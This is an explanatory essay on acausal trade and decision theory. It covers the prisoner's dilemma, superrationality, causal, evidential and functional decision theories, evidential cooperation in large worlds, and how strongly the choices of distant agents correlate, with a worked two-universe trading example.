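# Acausal trade between agents who cannot interact

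## What acausal trade is and what it requires

Acausal trade is an exchange between two agents who have no causal contact, so no message, payment or threat can pass between them. Each gives something up to do what the other values, because it predicts that the other will do the same. They might live in regions of space so distant that light from one can never reach the other, or in separate universes, if there are any. *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, calls it a "speculative form of cooperation". That description is fair, since nobody could ever observe both halves of such a trade.

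Acausal trade is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. If it works, an agent can have a selfish reason to spend resources on the goals of strangers it will never meet, and can expect strangers to do the same for its goals in places it will never reach.

*Acausal Trade*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares two games against a copy of oneself. If the copy is in the next room, the two choose without contact but interact afterwards. The trade is "fully" acausal only when the copy is in the next universe, because then the two never interact and neither can thank or punish the other.

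Ordinary trade can resemble acausal trade when one side cannot check on the other. Suppose a woman pays a gardener in advance to tend her grave. She will never see the work, but the trade is still causal, because she found the gardener, they talked, and he tends the grave because her money reached him. Acausal traders have no such links, and each party's prediction of the other takes the place of the money. An obvious objection is that if nothing I do can reach my partner, I get my partner's gift whether or not I give anything, so I have no reason to give. *Acausal trade* (Fox 2012), an article for the wiki of the rationality forum LessWrong, discusses this as the possibility of "cheating". The usual reply is that the partner gives only if it expects me to give, and that a good enough predictor would also foresee my backing out at the last moment. The trade therefore depends on the partner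 correctly predicting what I do.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Acausal trade is meant to solve a problem much older than the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces the problem with a story about caps. Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue. Both prefer two caps to one, and either cap to none. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Bill does better by keeping his whatever Rose does. If she gives him hers, he has two caps instead of one, and if she keeps hers, he has one instead of none. The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap.

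This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named the game and supplied a version in which two prisoners each decide whether to confess. Each player can cooperate or defect, and there are four possible payoffs: the temptation T for a lone defector, the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, and the "sucker" payoff S for a lone cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then *dominates* cooperating, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both players are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

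People manage to swap caps by handing them over at the same moment, signing contracts, or remembering who cheated last time. These remedies change the game, and all of them require contact. Agents in separate universes face the one-shot version of the dilemma, with no later rounds and no court to enforce a contract.

### Two agents in two universes

In an example made up for this report, two agents, A and B, live in separate universes, and each controls 100 units of resources. A wants forests and B wants music. Each cares equally about its goal in both universes, so A values a forest in B's universe as much as one in its own. Spending x units on a goal in one universe is worth √x to the agent with that goal, and an agent's total is the sum over both universes. The square root represents diminishing returns, since the first forest matters more to A than the hundredth.

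Without trade, A spends all 100 units on forests at home and B spends nothing on forests, so A's total is √100 = 10. B's total is also 10. If both instead split their resources evenly between forests and music, each universe has 50 units' worth of forests, and A gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1. B gets the same from music.

If A keeps everything while B splits, A gets 10 at home and about 7.1 from B's universe, for a total of about 17.1. B gets only √50, about 7.1, from its own universe. The table shows all four cases, with A's total first.

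| | B splits evenly | B keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| A splits evenly | 14.1, 14.1 | 7.1, 17.1 |
| A keeps everything | 17.1, 7.1 | 10, 10 |

Since 17.1 > 14.1 > 10 > 7.1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Splitting lowers A's payoff by about 2.9 whatever B does, from 17.1 to 14.1 if B splits and from 10 to 7.1 if B does not. It raises B's payoff by about 7.1. Each party can therefore help the other much more than it hurts itself, but neither has an ordinary way to make its help conditional on the other's.

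The agents also could not do better by tossing a coin to decide who splits and who keeps. Each would get 12.1 on average, the mean of 17.1 and 7.1, which is less than each gets if both split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a game a "pure" prisoner's dilemma, one in which no mixture of moves is better for both than full cooperation.

What A should do depends on which decision theory it follows. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. A's choice has no effects on B, so A keeps everything rather than give up the 2.9. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, counting what the act is evidence for as well as what it causes. If A's splitting would be good evidence that B splits too, splitting may be worth the loss. Under functional decision theory (FDT) and its relative,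 updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the output, or the policy, that would be best for its decision procedure to have wherever that procedure is run or predicted. If B decides by working through A's procedure, A has to consider what the procedure yields in B's universe as well as its own. Philosophers disagree about which of these theories is right, and CDT has many defenders.

### From superrationality to cooperation across a large universe

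The earliest arguments for cooperating in a one-shot dilemma concerned players who are alike. In papers of 1977 and 1985, the philosopher Lawrence H. Davis argued from symmetry that rational players should cooperate under certain conditions, as *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) recounts. Davis was not quite the first, since *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) also cites pages from Anatol Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966).

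The argument became widely known through the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who named it in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column (reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter 1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each person would therefore get $57 if everyone chose C, but only $19 if everyone chose D.

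His reasoning went as follows. Suppose that the players decide by reason alone. Then either reason favours C, and all of them will send C, or it favours D, and all of them will send D. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Mixed results drop out, and a player need only ask which of the two uniform results is better. The answer is $57, so the player should send C. (Most of his friends sent D.)

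To address the common suspicion that this argument relies on some magical influence, Hofstadter described a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. Someone who writes 49, then checks the sum and corrects it to 39, changes their expectation of what the envelopes contain but not the contents themselves. Hofstadter thought that a player who moves from D to C should revise their expectations about the other players in the same way. He called reasoners *superrational* when each is rational, relies on the others being rational, and relies on the others relying on it in turn.

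Superrationality thus applies to similar reasoners who face the same problem. A and B would be superrational if they knew that they think alike and that their positions mirror each other. Because of this symmetry, neither has to study the other in detail. But the symmetry is a demanding assumption, and Hofstadter had to stipulate it.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) made the idea part of a larger account of how a machine in a deterministic universe can make real choices. He treated the prisoner's dilemma as arguably reducible to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. He called the idea "subjunctive reciprocity" and saw it as a possible basis for ethics among people on Earth. LessWrong members had recommended the book many times, according to *Transcript*, a write-up on the site of his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

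Around 2010 to 2012, writers in that community worked on decision theories under which such cooperation would be rational, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010. "Acausal trade" became the name for a more ambitious version of the idea, in which the two parties no longer needed similar goals or ways of thinking, as long as each could work out what the other would do. By March 2012 the LessWrong wiki had Fox's article on the subject.

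Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, distinguished superrational agents, who rely on their similarity to each other, from acausal traders, who are usually described as relying on models of each other, for example because each knows the other's source code. Each trader adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. This policy is circular, because A must work out what B does, which requires working out what A does, and so on. Programs can escape the loop in some cases, but doing so takes real skill. Oesterheld suggested that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge already implies the correlation, so they do not need to model each other explicitly. For this reason he recommended superrationality to humans, and observed that discussions of acausal trade in the narrower sense mostly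 concern superintelligent AI.

Oesterheld's contribution was to apply superrationality to agents across a very large universe. He doubted that the argument is strong between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But if reality is large enough, it contains many agents who reason much as we do, have different values, and can never interact with us. Oesterheld used the word *multiverse* for any such reality, including a single universe that is infinite in space.

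Oesterheld illustrated the proposal with someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. She can reduce suffering a little further, for a gain of 1 by her own values, or build a flourishing society that would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about other things. An art lover lives somewhere else, in a world already full of interesting things but also full of misery, which she could relieve with little effort. If the two think alike, the first person's choice to be generous is evidence that the second will be generous too. Earlier writers, including Nick Bostrom, had touched on this possibility, though Oesterheld knew of no substantive discussion of it. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL).

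In ECL, a cooperator needs only a view of what similar reasoners across the multiverse tend to value, and a correlation between its choice and theirs. Unlike a party to a trade between two particular agents, it doesn't need to identify or model any one partner. On Oesterheld's account, an agent should help even those cooperators who could never help it, because its choice may also be correlated with the choices of others who can help it but whom it cannot help. In the two-universe example, A might spend half its resources on music for B's sake and receive its forests from a third agent, C, that it knows nothing about.

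### The conditions for a trade

For A to benefit from splitting its 100 units, many conditions must hold for A, B and the world they share. A weakness in any of them lowers what A can expect to gain, and several could each prevent the trade if they failed.

1. *A decision theory that allows the trade.* A must treat its choice as a reason to expect something of B, although the choice has no effect on B.
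2. *A real correlation between the choices.* B must be more likely to split if A splits than if A keeps everything, and by a large enough margin to repay the 2.9 that A gives up. A general resemblance between the two does not guarantee this.
3. *Partners who exist.* Somewhere there must be a B with resources to spend and a comparable decision to make.
4. *Knowledge of their values.* A must have some idea that B wants music. B must also care about music in A's universe, since, as Oesterheld points out, we cannot benefit agents who are indifferent to our part of the multiverse.
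5. *A way to predict the other party.* A might simulate B's reasoning, or prove something about its outcome, and B must be able to do the same with A. Agents who rely on similarity, as in ECL, can do without a model of any individual partner, but they then depend all the more on the correlation.
6. *Gains worth having.* What A gives must be worth more to B than it costs A, and the surplus must be big enough to outweigh A's doubts on every other point. The square root secures a surplus in the example. Other kinds of values may leave little or nothing to trade.
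7. *Agreed terms.* An even split is the natural bargain while A and B are in identical positions. If B had 300 units, or if forests cost ten times as much as music, several divisions would seem reasonable, and the two would have to settle on the same one without exchanging a word.

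## Decision theories that allow the trade, and why causal reasoners abstain

Decision theorists disagree about whether A should split its 100 units or keep them, because they disagree about how an agent should imagine an act it has not yet performed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the main theories as short formulas, which make it easy to see where they differ.

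### Causal and evidential reasoners

Under CDT, the value of an act d is E[U | do(D = d)]. This is the utility U that the agent expects if its decision D is set to d, given anything it has already observed. In Judea Pearl's theory of causal models, setting a variable means fixing it from outside, which cuts its links to whatever would normally have produced it. A's act then gives no evidence about B, so splitting only lowers A's expected utility, by 2.93. A causal reasoner therefore keeps everything, even when B is its exact duplicate.

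Under EDT, the value of an action d is E[U | D = d], the utility the agent expects on learning that it does d. Let p be the chance that B splits if A splits, and q the chance that B splits if A keeps everything. A expects 7.07 + 7.07p from splitting and 10 + 7.07q from keeping. Splitting is better when 7.07(p − q) > 2.93, that is, when p − q exceeds √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. Oesterheld's general rule is that the value of what each party receives must exceed the value of what it gives up divided by p − q.

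If B is equally likely to match A's choice whatever A chooses, the threshold is a match rate of about 71%. It is lower for smaller gifts. If each party considers giving only 10 units, A risks 0.51 to gain 3.16, so a difference of about 0.16 is enough.

A therefore cannot use EDT to decide without values for p and q. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) makes the same point about the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where an evidential reasoner needs explicit probabilities for the possible common causes of the two choices. An evidential reasoner who thinks B's choice is independent of its own has p = q and, like a causal reasoner, keeps everything.

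The standard objection to EDT is that it treats symptoms as causes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a version of the smoking lesion problem in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, but a standard evidential reasoner still abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A trader could make the same mistake if some physical feature common to both universes made the minds in them impulsively generous. A's urge to split would then be evidence about B, but only as a symptom of that feature.

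Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has noticed its own urge learns nothing more by acting on it. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler has been on. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that the versions of EDT that recommend smoking on these grounds also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, an agent that knows its motives well enough to justify smoking in the lesion problem might no longer get evidence about B from its own choice, and so lose its reason to trade.

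### Choosing for every instance of a procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to preserve cooperation without treating mere symptoms as consequences of a choice. In MacDermott and colleagues' formula, the agent sets its decision rule instead of its act, and counts the rule's logical consequences as well as its physical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two such agents to two calculators doing the same sum, much like Hofstadter's schoolchildren. It is incoherent to imagine the calculators giving different answers unless one of them is faulty.

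If B runs A's procedure, A has two cases to compare. The procedure returns either "split", which gives A 14.1, or "keep", which gives A 10. The other two cells of the table are ruled out because they would require one procedure to give two answers to the same question. This assumes that the procedure treats "my goal" and "the other's goal" the same way, regardless of which one is forests. A does not count the generosity caused by a shared physical feature, because that feature does not compute A's decision.

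FDT allows trade only with some agents. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an FDT agent stops cooperating when it meets an agent that does not share its decision function, such as a causal reasoner. When B's procedure is only similar to A's, or B's model of A has flaws, the dependence between their decisions is weaker, and A must again estimate how much weaker.

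The table lists the verdicts from MacDermott et al. and from Yudkowsky and Soares. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
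|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent Newcomb | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain (standard version) | smoke |

FDT and EDT choose differently in the transparent boxes problem because an FDT agent is *updateless*, meaning it picks the rule that would have been best before it saw anything. MacDermott and colleagues show that this feature alone explains the result, and that an updateless version of CDT would also take one box. Against a twin, cooperation comes instead from the logical view of consequences.

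Updatelessness matters to traders because information can prevent a trade. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's twenty-person game whose postal worker can judge the other replies almost perfectly and tells her that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Her own choice is now hardly evidence about theirs, so p and q are almost equal and she defects. All the others have heard similar news and defect for the same reason. If they had all been committed to ignoring such news, the postal worker would have had no such news to report.

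Learning which universe one is in can also prevent the trade. Suppose a fair coin instead gives one universe 200 units and the other none, and A learns that it is in the rich one. B has nothing to give back, so if A updates on this fact, it keeps all 200 units and gets √200, or about 14.1. But if both agents reason this way, each gets 14.1 when rich and nothing when poor, an average of 7.1. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before the coin toss. If both agents split when rich, each gets 10 however the coin lands. An updateless A therefore splits, even though keeping everything would now get it 4.1 more.

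Many people find that last step hard to accept. Oesterheld defends it by arguing that anyone who could bind themselves before the coin fell would do so. He concedes that the arguments are more complicated and less well established for an agent who never had that opportunity. A is such an agent, because A has always known how the coin fell. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) develops a version of UDT for agents who may be one of several copies. It relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one's own decision is linked to the decisions of others, and which are true if the agents hold them. He presents the theory as a practical way for agents to secure certain gains and leaves open whether it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

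### The partner who gives anyway, and the trader who cheats

The objection that B's gift will or won't come regardless of what A does repeats the dominance argument, which requires A to hold B's choice fixed while varying its own. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, identifies this as the assumption that underlies Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, and that superrational players drop. An evidential reasoner agrees that B's gift is already fixed, but denies that this settles what A should do as long as A does not know B's choice and A's own choice is good evidence of it.

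Evidentialists add that their way of choosing gives better results. Two of them who know they are alike get 14.1 each, while two causal reasoners get 10 each. The causal side answers, as James Joyce did in 1999 for Newcomb's problem, that the set-up rewards irrational people. A does 2.93 better by keeping, whatever B is going to do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one could invent a predictor to reward any silly rule, such as picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, but reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides. I doubt that either side can win this way, because the causal side compares agents who face the same B, while the evidential side compares agents who face the kind of B that usually goes with them. Where A has good independent information about B, though, the causal objection succeeds under EDT too, as the postal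 worker example shows.

The usual reply to the objection that A could cheat is that a good predictor would foresee A's decision to cheat, and a close twin would make the same decision. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an exact example, using programs that cooperate if they find a proof that the other program will cooperate. It is logically impossible for a program to defect against such a partner and still receive its cooperation, even though neither program's output causes the other's.

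Oesterheld extends the point to half-hearted cooperation. An agent that praises the trade but contributes less than its share has evidence that its partners are doing the same. A player called Dennis also cannot adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because his reasons for the exception are selfish, and every other player has the same reasons to make an exception for their own name.

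These replies depend on how well B predicts A's final act. B's model of A might capture A's general outlook but miss a late change of mind. The difference p − q might then be well above 0.414 for A's first intention but well below it for A's final act, which is the one that counts. In that case A would have reason to cheat even under EDT, and if B understood this, B would have reason not to give.

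### Whether the symmetry argument is a fallacy

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument from symmetry "the fallacy of the twins" because, he objects, it assumes its conclusion. Two rational players in symmetric positions may well choose alike, but each can still choose either act. If keeping is rational, both keep and get 10 each, which is just as symmetric as both splitting. Symmetry therefore can't show that splitting is rational.

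This is a fair criticism of Hofstadter's strict version, which rules out mixed results from the start. Fourny proves that the moves it selects always pass two tests devised by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass for players who think their choices may depend on each other. One test removes a move only if its best payoff is lower than another move's worst. In the two-universe example, splitting yields 7.1 to 14.1 and keeping yields 10 to 17.1, so both survive, and the proof gives A no reason to prefer splitting.

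The evidential argument does not need the strict premise, because an evidential reasoner can assign a probability to the outcome where A keeps and B splits. The argument requires only that p − q exceed 0.414. The dispute is then about whether A is justified in believing the difference is that large, and whether evidence of this kind should guide choice at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares recount that in 1979 the philosopher David Lewis showed that a prisoner's dilemma between twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In the trade, B's gift corresponds to the million in the closed box, and the 2.93 that A can save to the visible thousand. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, concluded that anyone who takes both boxes should also defect. Oesterheld cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, published in 2014, in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes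 and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

Despite the equivalence, the two problems require links of very different strength. With $1,000,000 against $1,000, an evidential reasoner takes one box if p − q exceeds 0.001, so a predictor barely better than chance is enough. An even split between A and B needs a link about 400 times as strong, so someone who takes one box without hesitation may still reasonably refuse the trade.

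### How a causal reasoner might still take part

A causal reasoner may be unsure whether it is the original or a simulation. Suppose that B predicts A by running a detailed simulation of A, and splits if the simulated A splits. If A is the simulation, its choice to split causes B to split, for a gain of 7.07. If A is the original, it loses 2.93 by splitting. A causal reasoner therefore splits if its credence in being the simulation is above 0.293. Adam Elga argued in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004) that someone who learns of a duplicate with the same experiences should think it equally likely that they are the duplicate, which would give A a credence of one half, high enough for it to split.

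The argument works only if the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives, as Oesterheld notes for Newcomb's problem. A meets this condition because it values forests in either universe, but an agent that wanted only its own enjoyment would not. B must also predict A by running a simulation that A could mistake for itself. The argument doesn't apply if B relies on a proof, a rough model or a general resemblance.

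Causal reasoners can also change themselves in advance. In one of Oesterheld's cases, you have a book on self-hypnosis and learn that someone will copy you atom by atom tonight, and that you and the copies will play a donation game tomorrow. A causal reasoner who cares only about its own winnings will hypnotise itself today into cooperating tomorrow, because that causes every copy to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal reasoner would pay to be bound to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast, but would refuse to be bound to abstain in the lesion problem.

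Committing in advance does not help A trade with B, because nothing A does to itself, however early, can affect how B predicts it from another universe. Oesterheld concludes that such commitments do not lead causal reasoners to full cooperation across a multiverse. He sees a partial exception in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches. A commitment made today would carry over causally to all the agent's near-copies in later branches.

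Some philosophers revise CDT itself. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) lists versions by Wolfgang Spohn (2012) and Roland Poellinger (2013) under which agents with identical source code cooperate. Spohn's models include how an agent's state of mind produces its act, and Oesterheld counts Spohn's theory among those under which agents cooperate with twins but still ignore mere symptoms. A defender of ordinary CDT can object that A's decision has no physical influence on B's, so any theory that lets A choose as if it did abandons the causal principle in dispute.

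### The Evidentialist's Wager

Even a convinced causal decision theorist should probably not be certain that the theory is right. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that, if the universe is large, this small doubt is enough to make an altruist act as an evidential reasoner would in most cases.

In their main example, one box holds a single dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second, closed box holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory (CDT), taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the closed box. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only the closed box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. An agent who has 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT, and who weights the stakes by these credences,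 still takes both.

If other agents face similar choices and reason in similar ways, taking one box becomes evidence that they will save more lives too. This raises the stakes under EDT but leaves them at one life under CDT. The stakes under EDT need to grow by a factor of 11.25 to outweigh the 99%. If the agent's choice raises each other agent's chance of taking one box by just one percentage point, 1,025 such agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, given Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

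The argument depends on weighing rival decision theories by their stakes, which a simple case is meant to support. Suppose you face Newcomb's problem with several lives at stake, and for $5 you could read a book from the distant future that settles which decision theory is correct. Refusing to buy it seems reckless. But by EDT's standards you would do better to save the $5 and take one box immediately, and by CDT's standards to save it and take both. Only someone who gives weight to their own uncertainty about the theories has a reason to buy the book. To make the stakes comparable, the argument assumes that a life saved is equally valuable under either theory, since EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about what is good.

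They admit that hedging of this kind leads to a regress. Anyone unsure about decision theories should also be unsure about the rule for hedging between them, and then about the rule for choosing that rule. One candidate rule is to follow the theory one finds most likely, which would block the wager. They leave the problem unsolved and make their conclusion conditional on hedging being right.

An infinite universe adds a difficulty, because infinitely many lives are saved whichever way the agent and its copies choose. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the options over ever larger regions centred on the agent. In a large enough region, any credence in EDT above zero is enough to decide the choice. Some readers will take that as a reason to distrust the method. The method also conflicts with the plausible principle that one world is better than another if it contains the same people,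 with some better off and none worse off.

The direction of the evidence matters even more. MacAskill and colleagues describe an evil twin who makes the same choice as you but gives the proceeds to a cause that undoes your good work. One such twin halves the stakes under EDT, and enough of them would reverse its recommendation. They reply that an exact balance between helpful and harmful correlations would be a striking coincidence, so the stakes will be high in one direction or the other. But knowing that the stakes are high doesn't help an agent decide what to do if it has no idea which direction they favor.

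This worry is concrete for traders because their correlated partners want different things. Suppose that the multiverse contains many agents like A and equally many like B, and that A's splitting raises each one's chance of splitting by one percentage point. Every B-like agent who splits adds 7.07 to A's total, and every A-like agent who splits subtracts 2.93, so A's splitting gains A an expected 0.041 per pair. With 1% credence in EDT, A should split if there are more than about 7,100 pairs, regardless of the 0.414 threshold for a single partner. A large universe might hold far more pairs than that.

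However, the proportions now matter a great deal. Treutlein shows in a general model that an agent must weigh what it gains from other types of agent against what it loses when agents of its own type compromise. If A-like agents outnumber B-like agents by more than about 2.4 to one, and A's choice is equally good evidence about both, splitting is evidence of a worse outcome for forests, so an evidential reasoner keeps everything.

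## How strongly the choices of different agents are correlated

An exact copy of A easily exceeds the margin of 0.414 required for an even split between two agents. Oesterheld starts with copies and then gradually relaxes the assumption. A near-copy may have lost a childhood memory, play better basketball, or have read about the problem in a different typeface. These differences don't affect the reasoning, so they barely reduce the correlation. It weakens as the differences begin to affect how the two agents think about the choice.

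Oesterheld doubts that there is a simple rule for how quickly the correlation weakens, but he points out that people judge such correlations every day by looking at the reasons for an act. If you see a woman with a wounded right arm bandage it with her left hand, you expect a man with a wounded left arm to use his right, but you don't expect uninjured people to start bandaging themselves. In the same way, an act done for a particular reason is evidence only about agents who recognise that reason. If A splits because it accepts the argument for acausal trade, it learns nothing about agents who have never met the argument or have dismissed it.

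### Many weak correlations

Most agents who do take the argument seriously will be nothing like copies of A, but Oesterheld replies that there are probably a great many of them. Suppose that 99.99% of the agents in the multiverse are not correlated with you at all, and that your cooperating makes each of the remaining 0.01% one percentage point more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion agents in that 0.01%, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. You will also help many agents who give nothing in return, but this doesn't matter if the gains from the 10 million are large enough.

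This can look like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, its expected value is still so high that you seem obliged to pay. Oesterheld replies that in his case the small probability applies to each of a vast number of agents whose decisions are mostly independent, so a good result is very likely. He compares it to drawing from a box of a million balls when each draw has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, where you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls.

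The comparison is too generous, because A's choice improves the odds of a good result without making 10 million extra cooperators nearly certain. Suppose that each agent is as likely to cooperate as not. A's choice can have a correlation of 0.01 with at most 10,000 others that are independent of one another, because the squares of those correlations cannot add up to more than 1. A billion agents can all be correlated with A this strongly only if some common factor influences their choices, such as how persuasive minds of that kind find the argument. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the number of cooperators will typically differ from its average by about 50 million, compared with about 16,000 if all the agents are independent.

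Even so, modestly improving the odds of a large benefit is an ordinary reason to act, and most of Oesterheld's reply still holds. The reply fails if the 1% has a different source. For example, A might be 99% sure that its choice is no evidence about anyone else's and 1% sure that its choice matches everyone's. The expected number of extra cooperators is still 10 million, but A will almost certainly give something up and get nothing in return, which is much more like the mugging.

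### Negative correlations

Weak correlations add up to something useful only if most of them are positive. Oesterheld considers the possibility that one agent's cooperation makes some others more likely to defect. Suppose you think 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered the question cooperate, and then learn that a randomly chosen one does. You would naturally raise your estimate a little. If that agent's choice were negatively correlated with the others' choices, you should lower your estimate instead, which seems odd. A few agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld sees no reason for evolution to produce many of them.

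An agent might try to make itself do the opposite of what the others do, hoping to defect while everyone else cooperates. It would have to find out what they do, and it would be committed to cooperating whenever they defect. It would also gain no control over them, just as someone bound to name the hundredth digit of π cannot make that digit a 6 by saying "6". If the agent's choice was uncorrelated with the others' to begin with, it could simply defect without modifying itself. If the correlation was positive, its decision to modify itself is evidence that the others are doing the same.

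Oesterheld also points out that three agents cannot all be perfectly negatively correlated with each other, because if B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then C does the same as A. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the covariance of two agents' choices lies between −1/4 and 1/4. It is positive if the agents tend to make the same choice and negative if they tend to make different ones.

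The limit follows from the fact that a variance cannot be negative. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the n agents' own variances, which are at most 1/4 each, and the n(n − 1) covariances between them, counting each pair in both directions. If c is the average covariance, then

n/4 + n(n − 1)c ≥ 0, and so c ≥ −1/(4(n − 1)).

For a billion agents, the average agent's covariances with all the others can add up to about 250 million, but to no less than −1/4. So if each agent is as likely to cooperate as not, the average agent's cooperation can be evidence of up to a billion more cooperators elsewhere, but of at most one fewer. Oesterheld tentatively concludes that it is prudent to assume that positive covariances dominate, since one's choice matters so little otherwise. He admits that the argument depends on how one's uncertainty is distributed over the possible covariances,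 and that it may not work at all.

The limit also protects a trader less than it appears to, because A cares about who cooperates as well as how many do. Suppose half of all agents, including A, want forests and half want music. All the forest-lovers make the same choice, and all the music-lovers make the opposite one. The average covariance is then exactly −1/(4(n − 1)), which the limit permits, but this arrangement is the worst possible one for A. If A splits its resources, every other forest-lover also gives away half of its own, while every music-lover keeps everything. The only argument against this case is Oesterheld's earlier point that it would be strange to find minds that invert each other's reasoning.

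### Whether correlated agents want the same things

A milder imbalance is much easier to believe. A's choice might be good evidence about what other forest-lovers will choose but poor evidence about what music-lovers will choose. A would then be correlated mainly with agents who have nothing to offer it in a trade, because they already want what it wants.

Oesterheld argues that agents with very different values can reason alike, because a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue whatever goals it has. He imagines twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars. If they reason alike, each does best by cooperating, as the players who wanted money did. He also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and the suffering-focused writer Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter to decisions but have quite different values. He accepts that values and ways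 of deciding may be associated in practice, but thinks it very unlikely that the association is strong enough to make cooperation unimportant.

A shared decision theory is not enough to correlate two agents' choices, however. Two evidential reasoners can reach opposite decisions because one thinks they are linked and the other does not. They also need to form beliefs in similar ways, at least about whether they are linked, and to have seen compatible evidence. Even one person may accept or dismiss the same argument depending on their mood or who presents it. Since a person's choice can be a poor guide to what they would have chosen last week, it seems unlikely to be a good guide to what an alien would choose.

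The next step of the objection is that such similarities usually come from shared origins. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike have usually inherited their similarities from a common ancestor, and less often evolved them separately. Two minds that satisfy all these conditions are likewise more likely to share genes, experiences or a design than to have become similar independently. Those shared origins also shape what the two minds value, so an agent who is correlated with A is more likely to want forests than a randomly chosen agent who accepts acausal trade.

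DiGiovanni (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies his scepticism to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

In the *Appendix* to *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Buhler treats the link between two players as all or nothing, and lets α be one player's credence that it exists. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, that player should cooperate if α exceeds 1/3. With a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4, the threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on how likely the other player is to cooperate if there is no link. The threshold doesn't depend on that likelihood when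 each player's payoff is the sum of what the two acts contribute separately. This is true for A and B, whose threshold for α is 0.414.

Buhler notes that being unsure whether a complete link exists is mathematically equivalent to believing in a partial one. Fragility therefore reduces α, but not to zero, and small values can add up over a large enough population. Fragility also weakens A's link with other forest-lovers. If it weakens both kinds of link in the same proportion, the balance between them stays the same.

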